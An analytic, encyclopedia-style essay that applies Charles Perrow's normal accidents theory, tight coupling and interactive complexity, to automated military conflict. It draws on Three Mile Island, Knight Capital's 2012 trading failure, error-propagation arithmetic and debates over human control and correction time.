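# Tight coupling and interactive complexity in automated conflict

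## Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow used two properties of technical systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling, to explain why some accidents happen despite backups, alarms and trained staff. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in sequences that are unplanned, unfamiliar or not visible to operators. Tight coupling is a lack of slack between events, so that a change in one part reaches another before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that a system with a lot of both will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen, however well people run it. He set out this theory, called normal accidents theory, at length in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999).

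The theory is relevant to automated conflict, meaning military or security confrontation in which software makes or drives many of the decisions to detect, classify, respond or attack. Software can remove some human errors from those decisions, but it may also shorten the time between events and add connections that no operator can see. According to Perrow's theory, these changes make a system prone to accidents.

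### Three Mile Island

Perrow built the theory on an accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. Reactors of this type have two separate water loops. Water in the primary loop runs through the core under high pressure and picks up heat. The heat passes to the secondary loop, where it turns water into steam that drives a turbine. The secondary loop therefore also cools the reactor, and if it stops, heat builds up in the primary loop.

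The trouble started with a leaking seal in a unit that cleans the secondary water. Piccard (2011), in a *Book Review* written for an Ohio University course, puts the leak at perhaps a cup. The water seems to have entered the air lines that operate the unit's valves and caused a false signal, and the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped at 4:00:36 a.m. The turbine shut down two seconds later, as designed. Emergency pumps also started as designed, but they were pumping against closed valves. Maintenance staff had closed them for a test two days earlier, and probably nobody had reopened them. Two lights on the control panel showed the valves' position, but a repair tag covered one and the operator who checked the pumps missed the other.

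Heat now built up in the primary loop. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and water, and eight seconds into the accident the reactor shut itself down by dropping control rods into the core. That ended the chain reaction, though decaying material in the core still gave off about 6 percent of the earlier heat. Pressure fell again, and at 13 seconds the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. The valve's indicator on the panel showed only the signal sent to the valve, not its actual position. Because the signal to close had gone out, the operators believed the valve was shut. The utility had installed the indicator after an earlier failure of the same valve, and Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, describes it as a parsimonious fix.

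All four failures happened within those 13 seconds, but finding the open valve took more than two hours and 20 minutes. Meanwhile, water drained out of the primary loop, and as the pressure dropped, the water left in the core began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure, so its gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly. Two minutes into the accident, two large injection pumps came on automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, enough to keep the core covered. A few minutes later the operators cut the pumps back because the gauge showed the pressurizer filling. They had learned never to let it fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a pressure surge can break pipes.

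There were other clues, but the crew explained each one away. The drain pipe behind the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe usually ran hot. About a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes, too many to be useful. After eight minutes the crew found the closed emergency valves and opened them, but this did little to help the core and added to their confusion. At 6:22 somebody closed a backup valve behind the stuck one. By then a third of the coolant had escaped, and over half the core eventually melted. Perrow (2001), in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, credits the decision to close the valve to the insight of someone who had just arrived, but one of the operators testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

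The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, blamed the operators, and the official inquiry mostly did too. Perrow objected that cutting back the injection was an error only in hindsight. Some of the manufacturer's experts had shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressurizer. After the accident, the company sent out new instructions to keep the pumps running. These proved dangerous when another plant followed them several months later, so the company moved back toward the old instructions.

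An earlier incident provides a good case against Perrow. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also wrongly cut back the injection. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island recorded that the plant was running at only 9 percent power, the crew closed off the valve after about 20 minutes, and nothing serious followed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers, but the memo was still circulating within the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened. That looks like an ordinary management failure. Perrow replies that warnings are always plentiful, that utilities were filing some 2,000 safety reports a year, and that investigators could pick out the one that mattered only because they knew what had happened afterward. This seems about half right. The memo described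 the same mistake that the operators later made, and the valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants. Perrow makes a stronger, narrower argument that the memo would have helped only a crew that already knew which kind of accident it was in, and that the instruments did not show this.

### Component failures and system accidents

Three of the four failures had happened before, and the fourth was in the newly installed indicator. The staff could have coped with any one of them alone. Perrow attributed the accident to the way the failures combined. On that basis, he distinguished component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail in a sequence the designers anticipated, from system accidents, in which several failures interact in a way the designers did not anticipate. He also called system accidents "normal accidents".

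Perrow classed an accident as a system accident only if several failures interacted in a way that operators neither expected nor could readily understand, regardless of how much damage it did. When a crane's cable snaps and its load falls on a boiler, several things break, but the accident does not qualify because the cause is obvious and the operator knew it could happen. Most of the famous disasters do not qualify either. Perrow excluded the space shuttle Challenger, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because, in his view, people in each case had made large and avoidable mistakes. He thought system accidents were rare even in nuclear power. By his estimates, as Piccard reports them, American plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year. A tenth of these described accidents, meaning damage that spread beyond a single part or unit, and 5 to 10 percent of the accidents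 were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 a year, nearly all without serious harm.

Perrow thought that redundancy, the usual engineering answer to failure, could make things worse. Every added part, such as a second pump or alarm, can fail and can also affect other parts. A single cause may also disable both a part and the backup that is supposed to be independent of it, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Safety devices have even started accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that the builders had added as an extra precaution broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

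### The two properties in detail

Perrow did not measure complexity or coupling. He listed the features by which an observer can recognize them.

Interactions tend to be complex when parts sit close together without belonging to the same step of the process, when one component serves several subsystems, or when feedback loops and controls affect each other. They also tend to be complex when substitutes for parts or people are hard to find, when operators must infer the state of the system from indirect readings, as with the missing water gauge at Three Mile Island, or when nobody fully understands the process. Perrow illustrated proximity with the oil tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to lie where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, ran along a shaft into the hot engine room next door, evaporated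 and exploded. Nobody had designed this connection between the cargo and the engine. The crew, perhaps not realizing that oil was burning, turned water hoses on it and spread the fire.

Perrow calls interactions linear, as opposed to complex, when parts affect each other in an expected order, or at least visibly. The great majority of interactions in every system are linear, even in the most dangerous systems. Piccard puts the share at perhaps 99 percent in linear systems and 90 percent in complex ones.

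For tight coupling the list is shorter:

- The process cannot wait. Once it has started, it runs at its own speed.
- The order of steps is fixed.
- Only one route leads to the goal.
- There is little slack in supplies, equipment or people.
- Buffers, backups and substitutes exist only where designers put them in beforehand.

A buffer is anything that stops or delays the spread of an error, such as a waiting period or an automatic halt. Buffers matter most in an emergency, when people in a loosely coupled system can usually improvise one, while people in a tightly coupled system mostly have to rely on the ones its designers provided. Three Mile Island was an exception, because the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that weren't designed for the job. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

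Coupling is also a matter of degree, and designers have some choice about it. According to Perrow, the steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox reactors could boil dry within two or three minutes of losing their water, while those in other firms' designs took 15 or even 30 minutes. He adds that the faster design was commercially attractive because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped. Power level also affected how much time operators had. At Davis-Besse, the valve failed in the same way as at Three Mile Island and the operators made the same mistake, but the reactor was at 9 percent power, so they had time to find out what was wrong. The crew at Three Mile Island, operating at 97 percent, did not have that time. Two incidents at different plants are not a controlled comparison, but they show the value of slack in a system.

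In Perrow's theory, interactive complexity produces unexpected failures, and tight coupling leaves people little time to understand them. Perrow charted the two properties as axes, which gives four quadrants. Dams, power grids and railways are tightly coupled but linear, so a dam can fail quickly and disastrously, but engineers will understand why. Most manufacturing and the post office are linear and loosely coupled. Universities are complex and loosely coupled. Odd things often happen in them, but there is time to find a substitute teacher or reverse a decision. The dangerous quadrant, where interactions are complex and coupling is tight, contains nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning.

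Perrow did not treat all military activity as one kind. He grouped "military adventures" with universities, as complex but loosely coupled, presumably because a commander in the field can usually pause or try another way. Automation could in principle make some military activity more tightly coupled. Coupling can also loosen, as it did in air traffic control once separation rules and narrow routes put more room between aircraft.

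Perrow placed all these systems on his chart by judgment. In a footnote reproduced in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), he conceded that he may have inferred a system's position partly from its accident record. It is therefore an open question whether anyone can test the chart.

### Central control or local discretion

Perrow argues that even a very good organization could not manage these hazards, because tight coupling and interactive complexity require opposite things of it.

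Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and in a fixed order, and only the top of the organization can see the whole system. People in different places have no time to discuss what to do, so they must carry out a prepared response at once and without arguing. In a complex system, small failures can combine in a way that no procedure covers, so complexity requires local discretion. The people closest to the equipment have the best chance of working out what is happening, and they must be free to set the manual aside.

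A railway can rely on central control and a university can leave decisions to its departments, because each needs only one of the two. A nuclear plant needs both central control and local discretion, and Perrow reported that he could find no way to provide both at once. At Three Mile Island, operators followed a rule that experts had written in advance, but it was wrong for that situation. If the plant had told its operators to trust their own judgment over the manual, another crew would at some point have improvised and caused damage that the manual would have prevented.

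Scholars still disagree about how strict this dilemma is. Perrow calls it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to be centralized and decentralized at the same time, so he does not rule it out. He also described operators in chemical plants who overrode the automatic controls and shut down the affected parts by hand. His rivals think that good organizations do switch between centralized and decentralized control.

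### What "normal" means and what follows from it

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are common, as many readers assume. He compared them to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." They are rare because several failures have to coincide in just the right way.

Catastrophes are rarer still, since an accident must also happen where it can harm many people. After the Bhopal disaster, which killed thousands of people in India in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal, because the wind, the location or something else was different. Perrow concludes that a long run without catastrophe may owe a lot to circumstances that nobody controls. However, this makes his own theory hard to refute, because a claim about rare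 but inevitable events is consistent with almost any safe record.

Perrow revised the theory in one respect. Before 2000, many people feared that date errors in computers would set off failures around the world. After extensive repairs, some systems still failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He wrote that the theory suits single systems whose parts are wired together better than loose networks of separate systems. This limits the theory's application to conflict, where the parts belong to different organizations and often to enemies.

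If accidents are inherent in a system, trying harder will not remove them, and society has three choices: live with the risk, shut the system down, or redesign it so that its interactions are more linear and its coupling looser. Perrow chose among these by asking how large a catastrophe the system could cause and how much society would lose by doing without it. According to Piccard's summary, he would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted some shipping and DNA research, and tolerated chemical plants, mining and air traffic control while improving them. His verdict on nuclear weapons assumes that society would lose little by giving them up, and a government whose rival keeps its arsenal is unlikely to agree. Similarly, how much the owner of an automated weapon would lose by making it slower and safer depends on how fast the opponent's system is.

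In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree that complexity and tight coupling raise risk but deny that they make accidents inevitable. In their view, Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which they rank among the least effective. Designers can also remove the hazard, simplify the system or separate its parts. They can limit the harm without foreseeing its cause, as a shipbuilder does by providing lifeboats. Perrow also recommended redesign, so the disagreement is over how often a useful system can be made simpler and more loosely coupled and still do its job. Perrow thought that people accept complexity and tight coupling because these make a system more productive, and that giving them up would be expensive. Dulac and colleagues think a simpler design can usually achieve the same basic goals,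 though somewhat less efficiently.

### Degrees of human control in automated conflict

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applied Perrow's theory to weapons and distinguished three arrangements, which differ in how much a person can do when the machine goes wrong. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task and then stops until a person approves the next step, so a weapon needs approval for each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine keeps operating under supervision unless a person halts it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time. A household thermostat works this way while its owner is away, because the owner can't tell whether it worked until coming home.

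Scharre distinguishes these arrangements by how long a failing system goes on acting before a person can correct it. This is close to correction time, which is how long it takes to notice an error, understand it and stop its effects. A weapon with a human in the loop can fail too, but the failure should stop at the next request for approval. With the human out of the loop, a weapon could in the worst case keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type with the same flaw could do so at the same time. The middle arrangement, in which a person supervises the weapon, is the hardest to judge, because a supervisor who cannot react fast enough adds very little protection.

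Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others developed high-reliability theory, the main rival to Perrow's account. They argue that some organizations run hazardous technology with almost no serious accidents because of how they are organized. Their cases include air traffic control and aircraft carriers. According to Leveson and colleagues' summary, they credit the good record to technical expertise, a high priority on safety, close attention to problems and a habit of learning from them.

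## Whether faster decisions tighten coupling

The usual argument that automation makes accidents more likely compares two intervals. The propagation time is how long an error takes to cause the next harmful event, and the correction time is how long it takes to correct the error. Mistakes stay small if correction usually comes first. Otherwise, harm builds up while the operators are still working out what is wrong, as happened at Three Mile Island. Faster decisions shorten the propagation time, so they should tighten coupling unless correction speeds up as well.

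### Independent errors

Suppose a system makes λ decisions a minute, each decision has a probability p of being wrong, and correcting an error takes T minutes. On average, the system makes λp wrong decisions a minute, so it makes λpT in the time it takes to correct one. This assumes that errors are independent and that λ, p and T are constant.

Suppose, for illustration, that a human crew makes one decision a minute, gets 2 percent of them wrong and needs five minutes to correct a mistake. In those five minutes it commits, on average, 1 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 wrong acts. Software that makes 600 decisions a minute and gets 0.1 percent of them wrong has one-twentieth the crew's error rate, but if correction still takes five minutes, it commits 600 × 0.001 × 5 = 3 wrong acts on average. The chance of at least one wrong act in that time rises from about 10 percent to 95 percent. To bring the average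 back down to 0.1, correction has to come within 10 seconds, and a person probably could not diagnose an unfamiliar failure that quickly.

The comparison is a little biased against the software because it assumes that the faster system also makes more decisions in total. For a fixed list of 300 decisions, the crew needs five hours and makes six errors on average, while the software needs half a minute and makes 0.3. So a faster and more accurate system does more harm only if its owners use the speed to make more decisions. In a conflict they often will, since a force that can assess more targets will probably attack more of them.

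### One fault behind every decision

The errors may also share a cause. If a single fault makes every decision wrong, λT wrong acts occur before correction. This number does not depend on the probability p, so the software's better accuracy does not reduce it.

| Illustrative case, with correction in five minutes | Crew, 1 decision a minute | Software, 600 decisions a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acts if errors are independent | 0.1 | 3 |
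| Wrong acts if one fault affects every decision | 5 | 3,000 |
| Correction time needed to match the crew, independent errors | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Correction time needed to match the crew, one shared fault | 5 minutes | half a second |

The number of wrong attacks stops growing when the system runs out of ammunition or orders to carry out. A weapon with four missiles can make at most four wrong attacks, however fast it decides.

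Scharre makes much the same argument in words. He defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it could do if it failed, before anyone corrected it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how fast it attacks, how long correction takes, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. One of his examples is the Harpy, a munition that can circle for more than two and a half hours looking for enemy radars before diving into one. If its targeting software is faulty, it can destroy one wrong target, while a reusable drone with the same software could destroy one for every missile it carries. This difference matters even if neither weapon is especially fast.

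The total also has to be multiplied by the number of weapons that share the flaw. Human crews make mistakes too, but, as Scharre notes, thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at the same time. Weapons that run the same software can fail together fairly easily. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all eight suffered computer failures because testing had not revealed how the software would handle the change of date.

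### Errors that provoke further errors

So far the errors have come from one system and have not affected each other. In a conflict, one error may well cause the next, as when a mistaken attack provokes a real response.

If each error provokes R further errors on average, one original error leads to an average of R errors in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. The expected total, including the original, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. This total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99, so small changes in R matter a great deal as it approaches 1. When R is above 1, each round is larger on average than the one before, and the process has no internal limit. A particular chain may still die out early by chance. Otherwise it continues until somebody breaks the connection or the participants run out of ammunition.

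Speed does not appear in this formula. If R is safely below 1, faster propagation only makes the same small total arrive sooner. If R is above 1, speed matters greatly because it determines how many rounds take place before correction. Suppose R is 2 and correction takes five minutes. A propagation time of one minute allows five further rounds, for a total of 63 errors. A propagation time of 10 seconds allows 30 further rounds, and the formula gives more than two billion errors, so some outside limit would end the process long before that.

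Speed can also push R above 1. If each error could trigger two more and operators catch 60 percent of these in time, R is 0.8 and the expected total is 5 errors. If events speed up and operators catch only 40 percent, R rises to 1.2 and the errors multiply. This is probably the best reason to worry about speed, because a modest loss of slack could let errors multiply in a system that previously contained them. Nobody knows what R is for a confrontation between automated forces, though, and it would depend on the opponent's system as well as one's own.

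### Knight Capital

A trading failure in 2012 shows how much damage a shared fault can do at machine speed. Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

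The fault dated from 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The function had relied on a counter to stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or software switch, that had once activated the old function. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

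When the market opened on August 1, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending small orders long after each customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the exchanges, resulting in 4 million trades covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

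Knight averaged about 89,000 trades a minute, or nearly 1,500 a second, and lost about $10 million a minute. These averages are calculated from the 45-minute totals, so they can't confirm the formula, but they do show how much each minute of correction time cost. At the same rates, a halt after 10 seconds would have limited the damage to about 15,000 trades and $1.7 million. The true figures would probably have been lower, since only one of the eight servers was faulty at first. The other seven were working correctly when the market opened, so the router was generally accurate, but this made no difference to the outcome.

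Speed explains why the loss grew so fast, but not why correction took 45 minutes. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails to a group of employees, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes to find the problem before the first bad trade. Nobody acted on the e-mails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and its staff didn't generally read them when they arrived.

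Once trading started, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, which the faulty trades would have exceeded within seconds at the average rate, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The main monitoring tool did not show the limits and gave no automatic alerts. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate. The simple formula leaves out this effect because it treats λ and T as independent, whereas at Knight the high rate of trading slowed correction.

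While trying to find the fault in the live system, the staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so they began to malfunction like the eighth. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling water because they had misunderstood the problem and it seemed sensible. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a failing system from the market.

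Perrow's theory fits how the accident unfolded. Several small failures combined in a way that nobody at Knight expected, and the process moved faster than people could understand it. But the SEC also found that a check by a second technician could have prevented the accident, and that Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake, and it had fixed only that problem. A better-run firm would very likely have avoided the August failure, as high-reliability theory would predict. The SEC combined the two explanations when it wrote that, without proper controls, speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

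The trades also moved prices, by more than 10 percent in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for over half the volume. Other traders got better or worse prices as a result, but the SEC does not describe any other firm's software failing in response. R between firms seems to have been low that day, unlike in the 2010 flash crash, when trading programs with different owners reacted to each other.

### The case that automation tightens coupling

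Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, give the clearest version of the argument that faster decisions tighten coupling in military systems. They count time, visibility and the opportunity for people to intervene as slack. Automation can reduce all three by linking steps that used to have a person between them and carrying out each step at machine speed.

Their other points suggest that automation can also slow correction. Complex software is hard to understand, so operators may not know how it will respond to an unusual input or to their own commands. Operators who rely on it may lose the skill to take over. They may also stop looking for errors, a form of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny). In flight simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite, people who had very good but imperfect automation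 made more mistakes. They tended to miss problems the system didn't flag, and they followed the system even when their training suggested the plane might be in danger. If this carries over to weapons, raising λ may also raise T, as it did at Knight, though for a different reason.

Unlike airlines, military organizations also have a reason to accept these risks, because a slower system may lose to a faster one. Horowitz and colleagues expect this incentive to vary between states. A government confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike gains little from automating its response. One that fears losing its forces or communications may automate more of its early warning and tolerate more accidents to gain speed.

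Normal accidents also happen in manual systems, and the paper accepts that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. It mostly covers older software that follows rules written by people, which does well in predictable settings and badly in new ones. The AI models that militaries are adopting now can handle a wider range of situations, which should reduce some ordinary errors. However, if many units use the same model, they will still share its faults.

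### Speed and coupling are different properties

A system can make decisions quickly without being tightly coupled. If software analyses 600 images a minute and puts its findings in a queue for an analyst, a mistake stays in the queue until the analyst gets to it. The same software, working at the same rate, would be tightly coupled if it were connected directly to a weapon.

Leveson and colleagues criticize both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers for using "coupling" too loosely. Engineers distinguish several kinds, including, roughly, time coupling, where one event must closely follow another; control coupling, where one part directs what another does; data coupling, where parts depend on information from each other; and structural coupling, where parts are physically or organizationally joined. Faster decisions mainly affect time coupling. Automation may, but need not, tighten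 the others too, for instance by letting one program command several weapons.

Knight's router shows why the distinction is useful. Its time coupling was extremely tight, and the reused flag was a control connection that nobody had thought through. But the firm needed more data coupling, because another part of its system correctly identified the customers' orders as complete and had no way to send that information to the router. Some connections therefore make a system safer by carrying the information that stops an error.

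Leveson and colleagues also argue that coupling depends on the particular design, not the industry as a whole. Air traffic control handles fast aircraft, but its designers kept them well apart, divided the airspace into sectors and flight phases, and limited what passes between those divisions. Aircraft carriers have similar slack, at least in peacetime, because there are usually several ways to delay or divert a plane that can't land. On this view, these organizations owe a good deal of their safety record to engineering, which neither Perrow nor his rivals credited enough.

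This is a strong objection to the claim that speed must tighten coupling. It is less reassuring about conflict, because Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that a loosely coupled design may not achieve the system's purpose in an acceptable way. Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft apart, but an air defence crew has no control over the spacing of incoming missiles.

Checks can also be automated, so that correction speeds up along with the decisions. Aircraft already carry devices that warn pilots when they get too close to another aircraft or to the ground. At Knight, a program that compared outgoing with incoming orders could have halted the router in seconds. Such a check can skip diagnosing the fault, which is often the longest part of correction, because it only has to detect that 4 million trades are too many for 212 orders.

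Relying on a check that can halt the system raises two difficulties in a conflict. First, the check must not depend on the same data or code as the system, or a common-mode failure could disable both. Second, stopping must be safe. A broker that stops trading loses some business, but if an air defence battery stops firing during a real attack, people may die. A military designer therefore has to set a higher threshold for a halt than a broker would, and some real errors will get through.

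### Using speed to gain time

Faster software can also create slack if people use the time it saves for checking. Horowitz and colleagues make this point about nuclear operations, where they think automation, if used well, could give leaders more time in a crisis.

Faster analysis can loosen coupling by leaving more time for checks. In a hypothetical case, a warning system detects a possible attack ten minutes before the first missile would land. Analysts need seven minutes to assess the signal, which leaves three minutes for checking and deciding. New software does the assessment in one minute, which leaves nine. That is enough time to use a separate sensor that could confirm or reject the warning but needs five minutes after the assessment to do so.

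This works only if somebody reserves the extra six minutes for checking. Commanders might instead decide to respond four minutes after detection, perhaps to save forces that would otherwise be hit. That leaves three minutes for checking, as before, so the second sensor is still too slow. If they respond after two minutes, they have only one minute to check, which is less than they had without the software. If an opponent's faster missiles cut the warning from ten minutes to four, the software only restores the original three minutes.

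Reserving time for people also helps little if they can't use it well. Scharre gave the example of chess in 2016. A person working with a computer could still improve on its play in slow games, but when each move took only 30 to 60 seconds, the person added nothing and could introduce errors. In the warning case, nine minutes help because evidence from a new source has time to arrive. Without that evidence, an officer looking at the same screen might do no better in nine minutes than in three.

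Recent work on military AI leaves it unclear how armed forces will use the time they save. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) places decision-support systems in the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of military decision-making by the American colonel John Boyd. These systems mainly help with observing and orienting, which means turning raw intelligence into a picture of the situation. This is one reason for optimism, because commanders can in principle still decide and act as slowly as they want.

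Others expect the pressure for speed to reach those stages too. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), decision support based on language models speeds up the decision cycle and so risks removing the time for critical deliberation. The paper gives this as a reason to test such models, but did not measure it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that AI may improve analysis and detection, but that some uses of automation may leave less time for verification and political judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that the United States is already using AI decision support to speed up targeting in its war against Iran. The paper's experiment compared West Point cadets with the general public on a hypothetical target identification task. It suggests that the cadets' training makes appropriate use of AI advice more likely, though the paper says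 it can't prove this.

Official American policy puts speed ahead of checking. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy with the slogan "speed wins". The secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered monthly reports on "operational cycle-time" for seven leading projects. One is developing AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a commentary for the US National Defense University, Elise Annett similarly argues that the speed of decisions will be decisive, and observes that this emphasis gives less weight to shared international norms.

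Most of the speed the strategy calls for is in adoption, such as making new AI models available within 30 days of their public release, and it does not specify how long officers should spend on a target. But the public memo orders measurements of cycle time and not of the time people spend on verification. A commander whose superiors track only cycle time has an obvious reason to use any time saved to act sooner.

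### Speed and older software faults

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that scholars and policymakers pay too much attention to "novel" risks of AI, such as faster decisions, and neglect problems that have troubled military software for decades. Contractors often write the software with little input from its users, who try it only near the end of development, when major changes are expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions came at the concept stage, long before any operator had to react quickly. His case studies, mostly of naval and air defence accidents, trace confusing displays and known but uncorrected faults to this development process.

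Ding also notes that good indicators and alarms should loosen coupling because they give a crew more time to correct a problem. Poor ones waste that time. In one of his cases, the crew ignored the alerts because the display was too crowded to interpret. Knight's 97 unread e-mails are a civilian example of unheeded warnings. People had warnings in both cases, so a slower system would not necessarily have helped unless it also gave them a reason to look at those warnings.

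Knight's failure supports Ding's view of the cause, since it began with abandoned code, a missing test and an unchecked installation, but speed also mattered. If the same faulty code had sent one order a minute, Knight would have sent 45 unwanted orders in 45 minutes and could have corrected them at little cost. Software development largely determines how likely a fault is and how easily people can find it, and the speed of decisions determines how much harm the fault does before they do. Because these factors multiply, a military could reduce the expected damage by either improving its software development or slowing its decisions.

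The point also complicates the American push for faster adoption. Ding recommends short development cycles with early and frequent user feedback, and Hegseth's memo calls for putting AI in operators' hands and collecting their feedback "within days not years". On Ding's account, this approach could make the software safer. But the same memo lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any such requirement not set by law. Knight also faced a deadline, because the stock exchange program its new code was written for started on August 1. It began installing the code on July 27, without the second check that would have found the server it missed.

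## Unplanned interactions between opposing automated systems

Knight's accident started inside one firm and mostly stayed there. Armed forces operate among weather, wildlife, other people's radars and an enemy, and any of these can interact with their software in ways that were not found in testing. An enemy adds complexity that a nuclear plant lacks, because the enemy may try to cause failures and may run automated systems that react to one's own.

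### Surprises from the environment

Designers can plan only for conditions they think of. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which could handle an earthquake, a flood or a power cut, but not all of them at once. When a huge earthquake cut off its outside power in 2011, the reactors shut down and the backup generators started, as designed. But the earthquake also caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which came over the plant's 30-foot walls and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators.

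Military sensors also pick up many things that resemble weapons. In 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report American missile launches. False reports are harder to dismiss when several arrive together. *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, a late Cold War essay by the political scientist Bracken, describes this happening one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which called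 for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

Bracken argues that people treat such a coincidence as evidence in itself, because an attack would explain all the reports at once. He adds that coincidences become more likely as sensors multiply. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm on one night in 50, independently of the others. With 10 sensors, two or more false alarms will fall on the same night about six times a year, and with 40 sensors, about 70 times a year. But Bracken also thought that the extra layers of checking had made nuclear war from any single error much less likely than it was 25 years earlier.

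### The same mistake across a fleet

Units that run identical software can all fail at once, as the F-22s did at the date line. Suppose 100 crews each have a 1 percent chance of misidentifying a certain aircraft. If they err independently, the chance that ten or more make the mistake is less than one in ten million. Suppose instead that 100 weapons share one program, which has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that causes the same mistake. The average number of errors is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 weapons misidentify the aircraft.

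A common-mode failure, in which the same fault affects many systems at once, can mislead the opponent. If a fault in navigation software sends forty drones across a border in the same minute, the crossing looks like an attack, whereas a single stray drone would look like an accident.

Buying software from several suppliers should help, though perhaps less than a military would hope. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) discusses research on image classifiers, which often rely on patterns that people cannot see. These patterns carry over from one set of images to another, so models from different suppliers may share some weaknesses.

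### Deception and interference

Scharre points out that automated systems in war face enemies who try to make them fail, whereas everyone who operates an airliner or a power plant wants it to work safely. An enemy can break into a system's software, feed it false data (spoofing), or learn how it behaves and exploit that behavior, which Scharre calls behavioral hacking. For example, if an air defence battery always fires at anything low and fast, an enemy can use cheap decoys to exhaust its ammunition.

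Test results are less informative when an enemy tries to deceive the system. If software misclassifies one image in 1,000 during trials, that is its error rate on images that were not chosen to fool it. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which researchers searched for disturbances that would make a trained system fail, and found failures that random noise would almost never have caused. Some image classifiers fail when a single pixel is changed. An enemy will look for such cases, so an error that is rare in testing could be common in battle.

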